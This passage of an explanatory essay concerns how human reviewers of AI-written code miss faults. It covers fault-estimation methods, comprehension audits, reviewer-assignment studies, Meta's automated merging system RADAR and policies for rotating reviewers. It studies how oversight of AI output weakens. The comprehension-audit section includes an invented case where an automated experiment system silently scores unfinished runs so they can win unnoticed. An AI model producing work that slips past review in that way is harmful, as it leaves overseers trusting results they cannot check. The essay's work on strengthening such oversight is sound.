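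Shared blind spots are the extreme case, and familiarity could create them. Suppose that A and B have both reviewed one model for a year and no longer notice its empty tests. The batch contains 20 of these and 40 other faults. Since neither reviewer finds the empty tests, the estimate stays at 40 and A's detection rate still seems to be 60 percent, when it is actually 24/60, or 40 percent. Two immersed reviewers can get worse together without any change in the result, which is a good reason to pair an immersed reviewer with a fresh one. The estimate can also be too high. If A reads for security holes and B reads for weak tests, for example, they will find few of the same faults.

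Software researchers have tested the method on documents whose defects were already known. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, used inspections in which professionals at NASA reviewed four requirements documents, which specify what a program has to do. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). Some documents contained mistakes their writers had made while drafting, and the others contained defects that developers had discovered later in the project. Briand and colleagues tried every possible combination of inspectors and compared several formulas.

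The estimates were typically too low. No formula was accurate enough to use with two or three inspectors. With three, even one of the better formulas was typically off by more than 27 percent. With four or more, the formulas that allow some faults to be harder to find than others were typically off by 5 to 16 percent. Hardly any team will assign four people to every pull request, but a team might do so for a sample.

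A team could try to correct its estimates for the usual shortfall, but a correction based on past inspections would be particularly risky here, because the reviewers' blind spots may have grown since. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, did get better estimates by sorting the faults and applying a factor based on past experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits to adjusting estimates by the error in earlier inspections, and its data confirmed them. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, wrote that the field had many evaluations but too little experience of real use.

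For two reviewers, the estimate works best as a minimum. If the estimate is eight missed faults, they probably missed at least eight, provided they were looking for the same things and someone has confirmed that the 32 faults are real.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether people understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. They published the proposal in October for AI companies, where models now write most of the code.

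In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and study it without telling its contributors. They then call a meeting at short notice so nobody can cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI tool to find their way around the code but not to answer questions. For every important point, at least one contributor must be able to answer. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

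An invented example in the paper shows what this could catch. A team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team's leader tells the auditor that the system leaves out runs that stop early. The auditor asks to see where the code does this, and a colleague finds that it instead fills in an average score for the missing results, so an unfinished run could win. Someone had reviewed every pull request, and all the usual statistics looked normal.

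Nobody has yet tried such an audit at an AI company, and it would measure understanding rather than a detection rate. A reviewer can understand a change well and still overlook one wrong character, or catch a fault in code she couldn't fully explain. The audits also examine the people who directed the work, so a team interested in its reviewers would have to question whoever approved the change instead.

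Random audits are also better at finding a failure than at showing that failures have become more common. If 10 percent of contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90 percent chance of including at least one failure. But showing that the failure rate had risen from 10 to 20 percent would take about 200 audits in each period. Bodkin and colleagues expect a pilot of 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, so each period's 200 would take about 9,000.

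Their paper also has new data on human review in 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80 percent of the merged pull requests without such traces, much as in 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but that gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests, so it may come from a few very busy projects.

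Comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell much more. In June 2026, people wrote 36 percent as many on AI-written changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on changes without traces of AI. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention. It may, but the measure depends heavily on the length of the changes. At the early 2024 rate of about four comments per thousand lines, a 250-line change gets one comment. If the next change is 700 lines long and also gets one comment, the rate drops to 36 percent of what it was, although the reviewer wrote just as many comments. The fall on changes without traces of AI also suggests that something besides AI authorship contributed to the fall, unless many of those changes were AI-written too.

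Review coverage fell most clearly for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30 percent by 2026, or around 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout. This shows work being merged without another person's review, which is a different problem from reviewers missing faults in the work they check.

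Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable figures don't prove good understanding, nor do changing ones prove bad understanding. The other easily collected measures are also inconclusive. Approval rates and comment counts also change when the model improves, and even a perfect classifier of comment wording would show only that a reviewer writes differently now. None of these measures records whether the reviewer missed a fault they should have caught. They are useful mainly for deciding where to look, such as which reviewers' approvals to send for a blind second reading.

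### A trial that would isolate familiarity

Even a well-measured fall in detection wouldn't show that familiarity caused it, because the queue and the model may have changed over the same months. A company could separate the effect of familiarity from those changes by randomly assigning some of its reviewers to switch models.

The test would need two coding models that work on the same code base, and reviewers who have each spent months reviewing one of them. Half of each model's reviewers, chosen at random, stay with that model, and the other half switch to the other one. Everyone keeps the same modules, so nobody loses familiarity with the code. For each model, the stayers and the newcomers then review copies of the same pull requests, with the same planted faults at the same rate. If one model's faults are harder to find, that affects its stayers and newcomers alike.

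Both groups should also have the same workload, with the same number of pull requests a day, the same mix of sizes and the same other duties. Newcomers may well read more slowly at first. If the company lets them fall behind, they will have longer queues, and if it gives them less work, they will have more time for each change. The company could set the daily number low enough for slow readers to finish, and record how much time each person spends.

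The hardest part is that newcomers soon become familiar with the new model. If a reviewer counts as fresh for her first 100 outputs, and 10 percent of those contain a planted fault, she provides only ten results. Results from one person also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. If reviewers' detection rates typically vary by about ten percentage points, each group needs about 420 planted faults instead of 290, and therefore roughly 42 reviewers. A large company could manage this, as could several smaller ones together. Measuring every reviewer's detection rate before the switch would reduce the number of reviewers needed.

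Planting faults in 10 percent of outputs would probably make everyone more alert, so the trial might understate the harm that familiarity does when faults are rarer. A newcomer might also do well for a week just because the work is new, so the company should run both groups for some months and compare them week by week. If familiarity makes people miss more, the newcomers should catch more faults at first, and the gap should close as their exposure grows. If knowing the model helps, they should catch fewer at first and then catch up.

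## Who should review what, and when should reviewers change?

Until a company runs that trial, teams have to assign reviewers without knowing whether familiarity with a model helps or hurts. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how to choose code reviewers, but hardly any of their studies measured how many faults reviewers caught. They did this research mostly because firms wanted quicker reviews, a fairer spread of work and less dependence on a few experts.

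### Suggesting people who know the file

At most large firms, the author of a change chooses the reviewer, and the review tool suggests names. These tools usually suggest people who have worked on the same files before. Upsource, a review tool from the software company JetBrains, finds who wrote and who reviewed every earlier change to the files. It scores these people higher for frequent, large and recent contributions. It then removes the author, anyone already on the review and people with low scores, and shows at most three names.

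In *Does reviewer recommendation help developers?*, Kovalenko, Tintarev and colleagues tested whether these suggestions affect whom authors choose as reviewers. They reconstructed the suggestions for more than 21,000 reviews at JetBrains over two and a half years. The company replaced its scoring formula partway through, and the two formulas often suggested different people. If the suggestions swayed authors, each formula should have matched their choices better while it was live. On average, authors chose 47 percent of the first formula's names while it was live and 46 percent afterwards. For the second formula, they chose 49 percent while it was live and 46 percent before. Both gaps are smaller than the usual variation between months, so the study found no evidence of influence.

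This is probably because authors seldom need help choosing a reviewer. In a survey of 507 developers at Microsoft, 92 percent usually knew whom they would ask before they opened the review. Only 46 percent found the suggested reviewers helpful more often than not, and at JetBrains, where 16 people answered, 25 percent did. Authors also pay little attention to how busy a colleague is. Only 32 percent of the Microsoft developers considered workload at least sometimes, and about half thought it irrelevant.

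A coding agent has no preferred reviewer, so the assignment rule matters more when an agent opens the pull request. GitHub's *Managing code review settings for your team* describes two automatic rules. Round robin picks the team member whose last review request was longest ago, regardless of how many reviews they have open. Load balancing also counts open reviews. If four people share an agent's 400 pull requests equally, each reads 100, so each person's exposure to the agent's work grows a quarter as fast as a single reviewer's would. They also get to know each file more slowly, and none of them gets a break from reviewing the agent's work.

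Newer proposals don't account for exposure either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review process built around AI agents, but the process still selects human reviewers by their expertise, experience, workload and familiarity with the code.

### Spreading the work without losing the experts

Recommending reviewers by past work tends to reinforce itself, because reviewing a file raises a person's score for that file. In the projects studied in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023), the busiest fifth of reviewers did about 80 percent of the reviews. *WhoDo* (Asthana, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Microsoft used in five repositories. The system combines expertise with load balancing because earlier systems recommended experienced developers too often.

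Having a few people do most of the reviews also makes a project more vulnerable when people leave. Researchers measure this by counting files at risk, which are files known to so few current developers that a departure could leave nobody who understands them. Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, found that assigning reviewers by file ownership increased this risk by up to 65 percent. Choosing reviewers who would learn from the review and were likely to stay reduced the risk by 29 percent but also reduced reviewers' expertise by 26 percent, which Mirsaeedi and Rigby considered unacceptable.

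Their system, Sofia, chooses an expert when enough people know the files and a learner when too few do. This raised expertise by 6 percent and cut files at risk by 28 percent, with almost no extra work for the core team. Hajari and colleagues later added workload to the system and compared it with simpler rules. The table shows how the results differed from those with the projects' actual reviewers.

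| Simulated rule | Reviewers' expertise | Files at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose only past reviewers | +15% | +60% |
| Choose only learners | −41% | +72% |
| Balance expertise, learning and workload | +3% | −28% |

Choosing only past reviewers, which resembles permanent assignment, left more files at risk. So did choosing only learners, which resembles an extreme form of rotation, probably because many of them soon left the project and took their new knowledge with them. The balanced rule also made the workload 12 percent less concentrated.

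Spreading knowledge can conflict with catching defects. In *Exploring the Notion of Risk in Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2022) scored rules for assigning reviewers on how safely they handled changes likely to need a later fix. A rule meant only to keep knowledge in the project scored 5 to 37 percent worse than the actual assignments. Their own rule, which sends the changes it predicts are risky to experts, scored 80 percent better and still cut files at risk by 19 percent.

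The prediction step is a weak point. For the Rust project, the predictions' typical balanced accuracy was 50 percent, no better than guessing. All of these studies also replay past reviews with different reviewers, which can show who would have known the files but not whether the substitute would have found the bug.

Adding a second reviewer lets a team use both an expert and a learner instead of choosing between them. In simulations for *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer*, adding one reviewer to 1.9 percent of pull requests reduced the number of files at risk by 42 percent. Adding one to 16.6 percent of pull requests reduced it by 82 percent, so the extra reviews beyond the first 1.9 percent helped much less on average.

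### What happened when Meta changed the rules

Meta has tested its assignment rules on live work. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, report three randomised trials there.

In the first, which covered 82,000 code changes, Meta tried a new model for suggesting reviewers. One of its top three suggested reviewers took part in the review 73 percent of the time, up from 59 percent under the old system. The model's most important input was how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's changes in the past 90 days, which accounted for 34 percent of its predictive power. Whether the candidate had changed the same files accounted for 5 percent.

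The system favours reviewers who are familiar with the author, but only because familiarity predicts who will do the review. It has no information about who would find the most faults. If Meta treated a coding agent as the author, the system would favour whoever had recently read the most of that agent's work, and would drift towards giving the agent a permanent reviewer without anyone deciding to.

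The second trial balanced workload by dividing each candidate's score by a penalty:

$$\text{new score} = \frac{\text{old score}}{e^{\,0.1 \times \text{workload}}}$$

Workload here means time spent reviewing in the past week, and ten extra units divide a candidate's score by *e*, about 2.7. The system only reordered the five best candidates, so it never ranked an idle person with no relevant experience above all the experts. On past data, this seemed to cut the workload of the top-ranked reviewers by 73 percent. In the trial, with 28,000 authors, it fell by only 18 percent, because authors often skipped the first name and chose someone further down. They picked the first suggestion for 20 percent of changes instead of 30 percent. A rotation rule could fail in the same way if authors can override it.

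Balancing didn't make reviews faster at Meta, although Rigby and colleagues note that Microsoft's system had shortened them by 14 to 21 percent. Ericsson tested a similar system on 47 changes and decided not to adopt it.

The third trial covered changes that authors had sent to a whole team, where each member may assume somebody else will respond. For half of 12,500 authors, the system also named one person, chosen at random from the top three candidates. Their changes spent 11.6 percent less time in review, and reviewers didn't detectably spend less time reading them. Choosing among three qualified people is a mild form of rotation, so it's encouraging that it did no visible harm. But the trial compared this with naming nobody, so it provides little evidence on whether the same person should get the work every time.

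Meta later ran a five-week trial of adding a reviewer to its riskiest code changes, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The trial covered 15,794 changes that a model had placed in the riskiest 5 percent. Half of them got an extra recommended reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to merge without approval from that person or another suitable reviewer. Reviewers wrote 6 percent more comments on these changes, authors abandoned 13 percent more of them, and 9.6 percent more ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publication to merging rose by less than half a percent.

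These are good signs, but the trial didn't count defects, and it used the same model to flag changes and to measure their final risk. Authors could also avoid the extra review by lowering the score, so the warning itself may have caused part of the improvement. And the extra reader was usually not a fresh one. When Meta then built a new recommender for risky changes, past collaboration with the author made up 55 percent of its definition of a good reviewer. The people it suggested left more comments, but the recommender made no detectable difference to how many changes ended up below the threshold.

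### Taking the safe changes away from people

Choosing the right reviewer helps less when there is too much to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in the average change that people merged grew by 106 percent in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51 percent, which implies that each developer produced roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

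Meta's response was RADAR, a system that reviews and merges low-risk code changes automatically. It first checks who or what wrote the change and excludes sensitive code, such as anything subject to financial reporting rules. A model then scores the risk. Automated changes from sources with a good record can proceed if they are among the safest 50 percent. Other AI-written changes must usually be among the safest 20 percent, and human-written ones among the safest 5 percent. Next, a language model reads the code. Its confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10, and it must find only safe kinds of change, such as added tests or the removal of unused code. RADAR merges approved automated changes after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Any change that fails a step goes to a human reviewer.

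RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it merged were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

Those ratios partly reflect how RADAR selects its changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10 percent of changes contain 60 percent of those that cause incidents. On average, a change in the other 90 percent is then about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than one in the riskiest 10 percent, whoever reviews it. RADAR selects more narrowly than that and adds further checks, so much of the gap probably exists before its language model reviews any code. Adams and colleagues also calculate the rates from all the changes that RADAR reviewed, not just those it merged. If many of the others never entered the code base, they could not have caused an incident or needed reverting, so the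 rates look lower than they should.

Adams and colleagues say the comparison isn't causal, because Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. Sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers instead would show whether they catch anything that RADAR misses. The closest they come to such a test is a review of the incidents by experts, who apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

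A system like this changes both the amount and the mix of work for the remaining reviewers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and software merges the safest 500, which include three of the faulty ones. Reviewers then get 500 changes, of which 27, or 5.4 percent, are faulty, up from 3 percent. That should slightly reduce the tendency to miss rare faults. But reviewers also see half as many changes, and routine changes are one way to learn how a code base fits together.

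### Five ways to staff the rest

That leaves the changes that do need a person. The table compares five policies for reviewing one model's work.

| Policy | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent assignment | The same people review the model indefinitely | They know the code and the model well | Nothing interrupts habituation, and the team depends on a few people |
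| Full rotation | At set intervals, everyone moves to another model or part of the code | Fresh attention and wider knowledge | The team loses its context all at once |
| No two consecutive turns | A reviewer must do a turn elsewhere before she returns to the model | A break without a permanent loss of knowledge | The team needs other work for her, and the model may have changed when she returns |
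| Familiar reviewer with a fresh one | Both read each change separately | Each can catch what the other misses | Twice as much reading |
| Fresh re-review of a sample | A familiar reviewer reads everything, and a fresh one rereads part of it | Low cost, and it shows what the first reader misses | Most changes still get one reader |

Nobody has compared these policies on AI outputs. The best support for not using the same reviewer twice in a row comes from medical device plants, where recalls were less common when another investigator had inspected the plant between one investigator's visits. However, the predicted benefit of rotating investigators came only from a simulation, and the evidence on compulsory auditor rotation is mixed.

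Permanent assignment can also reinforce reviewers' blind spots if a developer trains the model on their verdicts.

### An example with 100 faults

An invented example shows why two different reviewers could catch more faults than two similar ones. A model's changes contain 100 faults. Spotting 60 of them requires context, such as knowing that another file depends on a rounding rule. The other 40, which might include empty tests, require little context but have come to look normal to people who see the model's work every day.

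A familiar reviewer catches 80 percent of the first kind of fault and 40 percent of the second, for a total of 48 + 16 = 64 faults. A reviewer who is new to both the model and this part of the code catches 40 percent of the first kind and 70 percent of the second, for a total of 24 + 28 = 52.

If two reviewers miss faults independently, the share that both miss is the product of their separate miss rates. Two familiar reviewers who each miss 20 percent of the context faults will both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of them. Replacing one of them with a fresh reviewer raises that share to 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, but lowers the share of normal-looking faults that both miss from 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, to 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent.

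| Reviewers | Context faults found (of 60) | Normal-looking faults found (of 40) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One familiar | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| One fresh | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Two familiar, independent misses | 57.6 | 25.6 | 83 |
| Two familiar, same normal-looking faults missed | 57.6 | 16 | 74 |
| Two fresh, independent misses | 38.4 | 36.4 | 75 |
| One familiar and one fresh | 52.8 | 32.8 | 86 |

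The mixed pair catches the most faults, but its lead over two familiar reviewers depends mainly on whether those two share blind spots. The lead is less than three faults if they share none and 12 if they have both stopped noticing the same things. People who have read the same model's outputs for the same months probably share some blind spots, so the actual lead is likely somewhere in between.

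Small changes in the assumptions can change which pair finds more faults. If familiar reviewers caught 50 percent of the normal-looking faults instead of 40 percent, two of them with independent misses would find about 88 faults and the mixed pair about 87. With the original detection rates, two familiar reviewers with independent misses find more than the mixed pair when more than about 69 percent of the faults need context. If only one person reviews, a familiar reviewer is the better choice when more than about 43 percent of the faults need context.

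The fresh reviewer's knowledge of the code makes the biggest difference. Suppose she has been reviewing another model's output but has maintained this module for years, so she catches 70 percent of the context faults. Alone, she finds 70 faults to the familiar reviewer's 64, and the mixed pair finds 89. This is the strongest reason to move reviewers between models while keeping them in the same part of the code.

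A pair also flags more sound changes by mistake. If each person independently flags 10 percent of them, the two together flag 19 percent. The second reader adds about 22 faults to those the familiar reviewer finds alone, but doubles the reading. If the extra work overloads both reviewers, their detection rates will fall and some of the gain will disappear.

Giving the second reading only to the riskiest changes would take less reading. Rereading a random tenth of the changes would find about two more faults. But if a risk score could put 60 percent of the faults into the riskiest tenth, as in Meta's example, rereading that tenth would find about 13 more. That is 60 percent of the benefit of rereading everything, for a tenth of the extra reading, assuming that the score detects both kinds of fault equally well. It may not, because a model trained on past incidents could miss the same faults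 that reviewers miss. It is therefore still worth rereading a small random sample as well.

### A policy to start from

A team that reviews a lot of AI-written code could combine these ideas as follows. Some evidence supports each part, but no trial of any part has measured how many faults reviewers catch in AI outputs.

| Part | Rule | Evidence | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One responsible person | Name an individual for every change that needs human review | At Meta, this sped up review without reducing reading time | That it also helps people find faults |
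| Load cap | Stop sending requests to anyone whose queue is full | At Mozilla, reviewers with longer queues missed more bugs | Where to set the cap |
| Learning period | Pair a newcomer to a module with someone who knows it | At Microsoft, comments improved over about five reviews of a file | That fault-finding improves at the same pace |
| Fresh second reading | Reread the riskiest changes and a small random sample | An extra reviewer on risky changes at Meta led to more comments and lower risk scores | That a fresh reader adds more than another familiar one |
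| Staggered changes | Move a few people at a time between models, within the same module | Inspectors often reported more on a first visit | How often to move people, and whether to do so at all |
| Check after a model update | Read more changes in full until the new version has a record | In experiments, old knowledge of an AI sometimes misled people after an update | How many changes to read |

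The load cap should come first, because it addresses a problem that every reviewer has, whether or not familiarity does any harm. The cap should count open requests as well as lines of code, and requests above it should go to another qualified person instead of waiting. If everyone is at the cap, the team has to produce less, automate the review of more low-risk changes or find more reviewers, because letting people approve the excess unread would defeat the purpose of the cap.

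During the learning period, the newcomer should write down her verdict on each change before she sees her partner's. Otherwise she may copy it, and the team would lose the benefit of a fresh look.

Staggering the changes prevents a sudden loss of knowledge. Suppose eight people review the same code base, four for each of two models. Every month, one person from each group swaps places, so that each reviewer moves to the other model every four months. Three of the four people on each model then always have at least a month's experience with it. A team with a single model could have its reviewers alternate between checking the model's output and either writing code or reviewing colleagues' work.

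After a model update, the team should tell reviewers about the change, since they may not notice it, and have them read a larger share of the model's work in full. Changing the reviewers wouldn't help much, because nobody knows the new version yet. About 150 thoroughly checked changes without a fault would rule out a fault rate above 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Few teams will get such a clean run, but the number shows that a good first week proves little. Reusing planted faults from before the update can show whether reviewers still catch the old kinds of error, but not whether they catch new ones.

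Automatic approvals need the same treatment. To qualify for RADAR, a set of standing instructions for Meta's coding agent must have caused no incidents for 60 days. That record is weaker evidence about future changes if a new model starts following the same instructions, so it would be prudent to restart the 60 days.

### The case against rotation

Rotating reviewers has a definite drawback, and its benefit for AI review is unproven. In the 100-fault example, a reviewer who is new to both the model and the code catches 12 fewer faults than the familiar reviewer until the newcomer has learned the context.

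The case for rotation is also weaker if attention fades early, as it seemed to among Florida's restaurant inspectors. If a reviewer's attention falls within her first 40 outputs and she reads 400 in a four-month turn, she does 90 percent of her work after it has fallen. To get most outputs reviewed before that point, a team would have to move people every couple of weeks, which would leave them little time to learn about the model. Slower rotation can still bring in people with different blind spots.

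The tests with frequent ChatGPT users suggested that models from different companies have a good deal in common, so reviewers who have stopped noticing something that most coding models do may not start noticing it again when they switch models. In a company where everybody uses AI all day, it may also be hard to find a reviewer who isn't already used to its output.

Reviewers of AI outputs probably differ in skill as widely as Florida's inspectors did, so training the weaker ones or giving the riskiest work to the best ones could help more than rotating everyone, and may be easier.

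The strongest argument for some rotation is that it keeps a team from depending on one or two people who understand a module, if those who learn it stay long enough to be useful. This benefit has little to do with attention. But an occasional second reviewer can provide much of it without taking the work away from the expert.

It makes sense to begin with fresh second readings and use the results to decide whether to rotate reviewers. If the second readers mostly find faults that depend on knowledge of the code, the first reviewers need more help with the material, and rotation would make things worse. If they repeatedly find simple faults that several familiar reviewers approved, and those reviewers had short queues, the team has a good reason to rotate reviewers between models.
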